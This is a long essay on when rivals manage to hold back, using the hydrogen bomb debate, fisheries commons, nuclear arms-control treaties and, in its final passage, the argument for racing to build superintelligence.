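About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born. Almost all of that harm would have fallen on people who had no part in the decision and knew nothing about the risk. By the time of the Trinity test, the physicists seem to have been confident that it was safe in this respect. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

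Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If that danger had been real, he would have stopped even if Germany had continued, so the second test fails in that case. A fire in the atmosphere would have killed the builders and their families at once, so they needed no agreement with Germany to make them stop. An arms race was a more distant danger, and each country could hope to come out ahead.

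### Eight advisers against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that it would take four or five years, but the test surprised nearly everyone in Washington. Teller and several allies called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In this design, a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the fusion would release hundreds of times as much energy as existing bombs.

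The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

They still supported developing other nuclear weapons. Their report recommended studying how to produce more fissile material and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also supported the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a small amount of fusion fuel.

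The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding deuterium would be cheap, so only the means of delivery would limit the weapon's size. A version carried by aircraft would devastate hundreds of square miles. Smaller versions were possible but would have no economic advantage over ordinary atomic bombs. The committee concluded that the Super would take the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

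No member would endorse a high-priority programme. All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, were reluctant for the United States to take the first step, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers outweighed any military advantage. They answered the objection that the Soviets might build one anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter the Soviets. If the Soviets ever used a Super, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super would be. The six also hoped that American restraint could set an example that would help to limit war.

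Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that it was wrong to begin developing it, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because the United States could very probably detect a test by another power. Detecting tests would have been a fairly good check on the weapon itself, since the whole committee believed that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

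The position of the six did not meet the second test for a collective-action failure. They thought the United States would be better off without a Super even if the Soviet Union had one, so their restraint did not depend on anyone else's. Fermi's position was closer to a stag hunt. Galison and Bernstein report that he reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop the weapon if the Soviets did. A pledge that each side can check is a sensible remedy for someone with those preferences. The opinion he signed with Rabi is less clear about whether a Soviet Super would require an American one, because it also describes the existing atomic stockpile as adequate for retaliation.

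### The case for building it

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided as well. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman their views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). He and two others advised against building the weapon at that time. One of them, Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

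The remaining two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted the government to approach the Soviets secretly about international controls, and to build the Super if that failed. Dean objected that a public promise not to build it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. He also expected it to do no good with the Soviet leadership.

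All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop the bomb in about the same time as the United States. Truman had this assessment in writing more than two months before he decided, but nobody could tell him whether the Soviets would refrain if he did.

In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. After Truman's decision, he tried to recruit scientists by warning that the country might fall dangerously behind. Other advocates argued that giving up the hydrogen bomb would make the United States a second-class power at best, and that building it was morally no different from building any other weapon.

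The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, were also in favour, and in February 1950 they asked for all-out development. The Defense Department continued to reason from the worst case. In a later memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, acting defense secretary Foster cited the Chiefs' position of November 1949 and argued that the government had to assume the Russians might be equally far along. He thought it would be "disastrous" if the Russians were first to have a force of about 100 thermonuclear weapons.

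Jervis uses this debate to show how much depends on how bad it would be to be exploited. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. One advocate predicted that if the Soviets got the Super first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In the worked example, the advocates put the worst outcome at −10 or lower, so almost no degree of trust would have justified waiting. The six advisers put it above 2, the value of both sides having the weapon, which made waiting the better choice whatever the Soviets did.

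Many of the participants changed their minds, some more than once. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war and opposed it in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer and Conant also backed it from then until the Soviet test, despite some doubts. Only Teller was consistent, according to Galison and Bernstein. Whether a case passes the three tests can therefore depend on the date chosen.

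Truman asked Lilienthal, Acheson and the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Acheson and Johnson favoured it. On 27 January 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to having given the Soviet Union details of the Manhattan Project's weapon designs, according to *John Ward* (2020). Fuchs had also attended a 1946 conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb.

On 31 January Lilienthal gave way, and Truman announced that he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved the Joint Chiefs' request on 10 March, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). He had first offered the Soviet government neither the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed nor the secret talks that Dean wanted.

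### Would waiting have cost much?

On 1 November 1952, the United States set off a device that yielded 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of TNT and about a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs. The Soviets tested a bomb partly powered by fusion in August 1953, but it yielded only a few hundred kilotons. In November 1955 they exploded their first true superbomb, in which a small fission bomb sets off a much larger fusion explosion.

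In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. York assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. He also assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and begun a crash programme of its own as soon as it detected the Soviet test of August 1953.

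| Scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst plausible case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have reached the superbomb within a few months of each other. York thought this gap would have mattered little, because building a large number of weapons usually takes several years after a first test, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. It also had a large stock of atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it tested a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb, probably more powerful than the device the Soviet Union tested the following August.

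He thought a Soviet delay was more likely because the American test of 1952 had shown the Soviets that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how the design worked. If so, the United States helped its rival by going first. The Americans would have worked faster from 1953 than they had from 1950, because they would have had better computers and the results of a 1951 booster test.

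*The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a history of a Soviet laboratory, gives this some support. Soviet physicists had worked on a design called the "Tube", in which an atomic bomb ignites deuterium at one end of a long tube, much like the early American design. They did no further calculations on it before 1949 because they had no atomic bomb to ignite it. The history reports that when they did calculate the energy gained and lost, the two came out equal, with an error of up to a factor of two. They still needed a better idea, as the Americans had until Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in early 1951.

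In York's best case, a delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, and they might have prevented the superbomb altogether. York put the likelihood of this at much less than even, but thought the chance would have justified a small risk.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believed that Stalin would have gone ahead with it whatever the Americans did, and historians of the Soviet programme have reached the same conclusion. Both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, which suggests that the Soviet effort was not simply a reply to Truman's announcement. If Sakharov was right, the six advisers were wrong to hope that Stalin would follow their example.

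But this does not refute York's claim that the United States could safely have waited for proof, because both of his alternative histories already assume that the Soviets would have gone ahead.

That claim seems plausible, though York had the benefit of hindsight. In January 1950 Truman did not know that the first Soviet superbomb was almost six years away, and his advisers had told him the Soviets could probably work as fast as the Americans. York also says little about how even a short, visible Soviet lead would have affected America's allies, one of Dean's main concerns.

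If York was right about the danger of coming second, the United States could have held back while the Soviets worked on the hydrogen bomb and caught up once they detonated one, so its case fails the second test. Truman's government believed otherwise, and a security dilemma depends on what leaders believe. The hydrogen bomb race may therefore have happened partly because Truman's government overestimated the danger of coming second.

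The first test is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether Stalin would have preferred neither side having the weapon to both having it. If he would have, the two countries may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge would have needed a penalty for breaking it. If not, they were in a deadlock, and no pledge would have helped. An American offer might have provided some evidence of his preference. York estimated that making the offer would have carried only modest risk, because the Soviet test explosion of August 1953 would have exposed a broken promise while the United States still had time to respond.

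## When have rivals managed to hold back?

The United States and the Soviet Union each built a hydrogen bomb without first asking the other to forgo it. But in 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, and since the mid-1980s the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths. Some villages have limited their use of shared pastures and fishing grounds for generations without any order from a government. Those who held back also had something to gain by going ahead, so their circumstances probably explain their restraint.

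### Fishers and herders who made their own rules

In the early 1970s about 100 fishers off Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best spots for their nets. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how the local cooperative spent about ten years working out a rota. Each September the fishers listed everyone entitled to fish and every usable spot, spaced so that no net blocked the next, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day until May, so all had an equal chance at the migrating fish. The rota took almost no effort to police, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

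The Alanya rules settled who fished where but did not cap the total catch, whereas the Swiss village of Törbel did limit total use of its common summer pasture. A 1517 rule forbade villagers from sending more cows there than they could feed through the winter, and the official who caught an offender kept half the fine. The pasture was still productive more than four centuries later. This is close to the "mutual coercion" that Hardin recommended, but the villagers arranged it themselves.

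Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with ones that had failed, and drew out eight features that she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit most also contribute most.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
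6. Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger groups.

Ostrom argues that small first penalties can work because most users will follow a rule as long as they believe others are following it. This makes their situation more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. A small fine reminds the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else, whereas among the 100 actors only a fine above 9 would have worked.

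In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner ran experiments in which volunteers drew money from a shared pool. Groups that could talk did much better than groups that could not, although talking should make no difference to purely self-interested players when nobody has to keep a promise. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

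Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of community-run resources and found good support for Ostrom's design principles. But researchers may prefer to write about striking successes, and a community that gets on well may find it easier both to follow the principles and to protect its resource. The groups in Ostrom's lasting cases were also fairly small, with about 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource and expected to remain neighbours. Fishers at Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, could not keep newcomers out. Good catches attracted larger boats, and the profits disappeared much as Gordon would have predicted.

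### Dividing the catch into shares

Large commercial fleets rarely have the close ties of a village. Some governments have instead given each boat, company or community a fixed share of the total catch, which the holder can usually sell. Holders don't need to race, because nobody else may take their share. In the earlier example of 600 boats racing for a limited catch, 200 owners could buy out the other 400 and make a profit. Holders also have some reason to support a cautious limit, since a share of a larger stock is worth more.

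Individual catch shares eased the race to fish for halibut in Alaska. By the early 1990s, the government was opening the main grounds for only a few 24-hour periods a year. After it introduced the shares in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Costello, Gaines and Lynham examined catches from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, including 121 that had adopted catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its recorded maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, about 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

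The main criticism is that the countries with catch shares, such as Iceland and New Zealand, already had capable governments and scientists. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for such differences statistically and still found a benefit. But catch shares normally come with an enforced limit on the total catch, which might account for most of that benefit. Catches are also a rough measure of fish numbers, since a strict limit can reduce the catch while the stock recovers.

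Timothy Essington (2010) examined fish stocks in 15 North American catch-share programmes. Catches and fishing pressure became steadier from year to year, and crews threw fewer fish overboard, but average stock size did not clearly improve. Catch shares probably end the race to fish, while stock size probably depends more on the total catch limit that managers set.

### Managed and unmanaged seas

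*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled trends for stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached roughly the size that managers aim for. In regions with less developed management, fleets took about three times as large a share of the fish each year, and stocks were about half as abundant.

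Rich countries do most of the stock assessments, so the study provides less evidence about the other half of the catch, including much of Asia's. Formal assessments can also be wrong, as the Newfoundland cod estimates were. Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared original estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. The original estimates for overfished stocks were generally too high, and many of the recoveries scientists reported at the time had not happened.

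The UN's FAO, which covers more of the world, classified 62.4% of stocks as sustainably fished and 37.6% as overfished in 2026, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). An earlier figure of 64.5% sustainably fished comes from a separate review that FAO published in June 2025 and describes stocks in 2021, as The Earth & I's *Except for Deep-Sea Fishes, Almost Two-Thirds of Fished Populations Sustainable* (2025) reports. A statement by the Marine Stewardship Council (2026), which certifies fisheries, compares the two figures but wrongly attributes the 64.5% to "the previous report two years ago". FAO's 2024 edition used an older method and gave a lower figure for 2021, which Vikaspedia's *State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture* reproduces.

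| FAO report | Year of data | Stocks | Sustainably fished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 edition, old method | 2021 | About 500 | 62.3% |
| 2025 review, new method | 2021 | 2,570 | 64.5% |
| 2026 edition, new method | 2023 | 2,665 | 62.4% |

The new method therefore raised the figure for 2021 by about two points. The figures in the 2024 and 2026 editions are almost the same, but the two reports that use the new method show a fall of 2.1 points.

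*Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) attributes part of the fall to further changes in method and the addition of new stocks. The 2026 edition has 95 more stocks than the 2025 review. If the existing stocks had kept their ratings, about 90 of the 95 additional ones would have to be overfished to explain the whole fall, which seems unlikely. FAO may also have split or reclassified other stocks, so the size of the real decline is uncertain. Weighted by catch, the sustainable share fell by more, from 77.2% in 2021 to 72.6% in 2023. Adding small stocks would hardly affect that figure, although re-rating one very large stock could.

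Over the longer term the trend is clearer. By the old method, the sustainable share was 90% in 1974.

The regional differences are much larger than any of these changes. The 2025 figures below come from Wyke (2025) and the 2026 figures from MSC.

| Region | 2025 review | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic | 100% | 100% |
| Northeast Pacific | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Southwest Pacific | 85% | 86.8% |
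| Eastern Central Atlantic | 47.4% | 47.1% |
| Mediterranean and Black Sea | 35.1% | 45.7% |

The jump in the Mediterranean is probably due in part to new ways of counting. FAO now assesses 12 stocks of Mediterranean hake separately, for example, where it used to count them as one. But fishing pressure may also have eased. *‘Plenty of fish in the sea’?* (Robinet, 2025) reports that the number of boats working there had fallen by nearly a third in a decade.

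An MSC official told Wyke that the Northeast Pacific is easier to manage because fewer people and organizations have a claim on it, while the Mediterranean has many countries with different interests. The Antarctic is remote and expensive to fish, which helps limit fishing, but Soviet trawlers still depleted the marbled rockcod around South Georgia within a few years of arriving in 1969. The treaty body that now regulates Antarctic fishing did not begin work until the 1980s.

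Tuna cross oceans and national boundaries, and fleets from many countries catch them, yet FAO's 2026 report rates just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks as sustainable. By comparison, only 29% of assessed deep-sea stocks were sustainably fished in the 2025 review. Regional bodies set the rules for tuna, and more of these bodies now agree in advance how catches must change as a stock grows or shrinks. Tuna fishing also brings in enough money to fund scientists and inspectors. FAO's fisheries director, Manuel Barange, considers poor management a bigger problem than illegal fishing, but he told Mongabay that setting up a similar system for low-value fish such as Senegal's sardinella would be "financially crippling".

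These comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of good management from those of wealth, but recovery after stricter rules is better evidence that management works than a contrast between rich and poor regions. All three species of bluefin tuna had fallen to low levels, and they are now recovering enough for managers to allow larger catches.

### Two new agreements on the oceans

A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on fishing subsidies came into force on 15 September 2025. It bans government subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks (with some exceptions), and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. In July 2026, India became the 123rd WTO member to accept it (Ambey, *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, becomes 123rd member*).

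By late October, 28 members had filed 78 reports on their fishing rules and measures, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Forty-two members, which account for almost 20% of the world's sea catch, have not joined the WTO's fisheries subsidies agreement. They include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation.

The WTO's fishing-subsidy agreement does not generally ban payments that make boats or fuel cheaper, which in the fishery model lead directly to larger fleets. The Maritime Executive's *Three Countries Could Scuttle WTO's Fishing-Subsidy Limit Agreement*, an opinion piece, puts harmful subsidies at about $22 billion a year. In March 2026, members failed to agree on a second set of rules that would cover boat and fuel subsidies. They plan to resume negotiations in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair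 calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). If they have not finished by September 2029, the existing agreement will lapse unless they decide otherwise.

The High Seas Treaty came into force on 17 January 2026 and had 100 parties by September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Its members can create protected areas outside national waters and must assess the environmental effects of new activities there. The treaty leaves catch limits to regional fishing bodies, as National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026) explains.

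The members will hold their first conference in January 2027. According to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*, they cannot approve a protected area before their second conference and have not decided how to police one. It is too early to tell whether either agreement will leave more fish in the sea.

### The plan to give atomic energy one owner

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of production, starting with the uranium mines. Like the sole owner of a fishery, it would have no rival to race. The plan would also make cheating easier to recognize. Because no country would be allowed to run a uranium plant, inspectors who found a secret one would not have to judge whether it was meant for bombs or electricity.

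Baruch also wanted violators to be punished, with no great power able to veto the punishment. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and work out controls later.

Each proposal left the other side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm while the Soviet Union might be building bombs in secret. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

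It is not clear that either government wanted a deal. Stalin's bomb project was already under way, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. The two countries may therefore have been in a deadlock.

### Banning the tests that everyone could detect

An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954 dropped radioactive debris on the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Scientists later found that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

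Underground testing was the main obstacle to a permanent ban. Seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who suspected spying, offered two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 relied on the same kind of detection.

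The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The signatories kept to the treaty anyway, probably because they could still learn most of what they wanted from underground tests.

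A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons in the nearly three decades that followed. In February 2026, an American diplomat accused China of secret tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

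### Keeping new countries out

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The main agreement against their spread is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

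Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check each country's records of uranium and plutonium. They count and measure the material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether any is diverted between visits. This works best for material that a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme, partly at sites they had already been visiting. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors go to more places and take environmental samples.

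India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Many other countries never wanted a bomb. But the treaty's inspections may have reassured neighbours that would otherwise have armed out of fear of each other.

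The bargain is also unequal, since the countries that already had the weapons kept them. Members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, most recently in May 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### Counting missiles from space and on the ground

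The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. They limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from, because satellites could count them. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The agreement allowed several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads kept rising.

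Inspections went further under a 1987 treaty that banned all American and Soviet land-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. A total ban makes inspection easier because finding one banned missile proves a violation.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave each side ways to check the other's compliance. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their weapons and their locations, and they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts stated how many warheads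 it carried and opened its nose. Covers hid the warheads' design, but the inspectors could count the objects underneath. A government that lied about many missiles would have run a high risk of being caught.

The world's nuclear arsenal peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had fallen to about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and most of the others were retired American and Russian warheads waiting to be dismantled. The treaties caused only part of this fall. They mainly limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and neither country ever let the other's inspectors routinely watch warheads being dismantled.

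The American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 by 1986, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing. The United States evidently did not think it needed to match every Soviet warhead. The end of the Cold War then reduced both sides' demand for warheads. In autumn 1991 President Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. They made these pledges without a treaty or inspections. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised, but both sides made large cuts.

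### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and data exchanges stopped. Even so, both countries said they were keeping to the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. President Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, calling the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was violating, and wanted a new one that included China. China has refused to take part, and Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

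The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump said on 19 October that he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). In mid-November the American ambassador to NATO said a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

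All nine nuclear states are modernizing their arsenals. The total number of warheads in the world is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones, and the pace of dismantling is slowing. The number in military stockpiles rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

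China's arsenal is growing fastest, from about 600 warheads to 620 in 2025. Even if it passed 1,000 by 2030, it would be about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile. France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads and stop publishing the size of its arsenal, and Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021. The end of New START's data exchanges has also made American and Russian forces harder for outsiders to count.

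### Five conditions that recur

Five conditions recur in the cases where rivals held back: there were few actors, cheating was easy to see, newcomers could be kept out, cheating was penalised, and the rivals shared a view of the danger. The table gives a rough judgement for seven cases.

| Case | Few actors | Visible cheating | Newcomers excluded | Penalty | Shared view of danger | Did restraint hold? |
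|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel's pasture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Northern cod, 1977–1992 | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Tuna | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Only with inspectors | Planned | Planned | No | Never began |
| 1963 test ban | Yes | Yes | No | Retaliation | Yes, about fallout | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
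| New START | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | No | Retaliation | Partly | Until it expired |

A penalty deters cheating only if the cheating is discovered soon enough. The usual penalty for breaking an arms treaty is that the other side starts building again. Suppose two states each get a benefit of 3 a year while both hold back, and 1 a year once both are building. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival finds out, and each state values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year. If the rival finds out after *n* years, a state gains by cheating only if 0.9ⁿ is below (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. It therefore gains if discovery takes seven years or more, but not if it takes six or less. If the head start gives the cheat a lasting advantage, however, the threat to start building again may not deter it, because the rival's response may come too late.

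The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years after joining. Yet restraint sometimes holds when nobody can check it properly. Bush and Gorbachev cut their short-range nuclear weapons without inspections, and the United States and Russia both said they kept to New START's limits for three years after Russia suspended it. Restraint needs less checking when it means giving up little, and the weapons these countries cut, or chose not to add, were probably worth little to them.

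Restraint is easier among a small number of rivals, mainly because each can watch the others and see that its own conduct affects theirs. That number can grow even if no one new joins the agreement. For decades the United States and Russia could leave China's small arsenal out of their treaties. As that arsenal grows, each of the three may start to compare itself with the other two combined. If the United States insists on at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States and China together, both demands can be met only if China has no warheads.

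A newcomer endangers an agreement when its actions make holding back worse for the existing members. Excluding newcomers was essential at Bodrum because new boats used up the profits. It mattered much less for the test ban, since French and Chinese tests added to the fallout but gave the Americans and Soviets little reason to resume their own.

Agreement about the danger seems to matter most when the danger is specific. The test ban followed public alarm over fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had frightened both governments. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Moscow and Washington also agreed in February 2026 that they needed arms talks soon, but months later the talks had not begun.

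Northern cod is the hardest case to explain with the list of conditions, because Canada's government met most of them after 1977 and still did not save the stock. The government did not have an accurate view of the danger until 1989, and then it put jobs ahead of protecting the cod.

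## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether AI developers could hold back, as the nuclear powers sometimes did, depends partly on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to stop needs a penalty for breaking it, while in a stag hunt it mainly needs good information. People who want to build superintelligence quickly often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In simple models, that description is right only if the risk of losing control of the technology is small compared with the prize, and some of the people building it estimate that the risk is not small.

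### The case for racing

The argument usually rests on four premises, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out before attacking it:

1. Developers could build superintelligence, or something close to it, soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's safety and prosperity depend on who that is.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

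If these assumptions are true, a country that holds back while its rival races ends up at the rival's mercy, and a country that races alone wins. Racing therefore looks best whatever the rival does. For this to be a prisoner's dilemma, both countries must also prefer neither racing to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence.

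Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of the case in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and that even a few months might be enough. He also thought the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

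Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that feared superintelligence would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the treaty. He did not think a close race would be safe either, so he wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at critical moments, perhaps for six months. This plan works only if the rival fails to keep up.

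### A model from Rand

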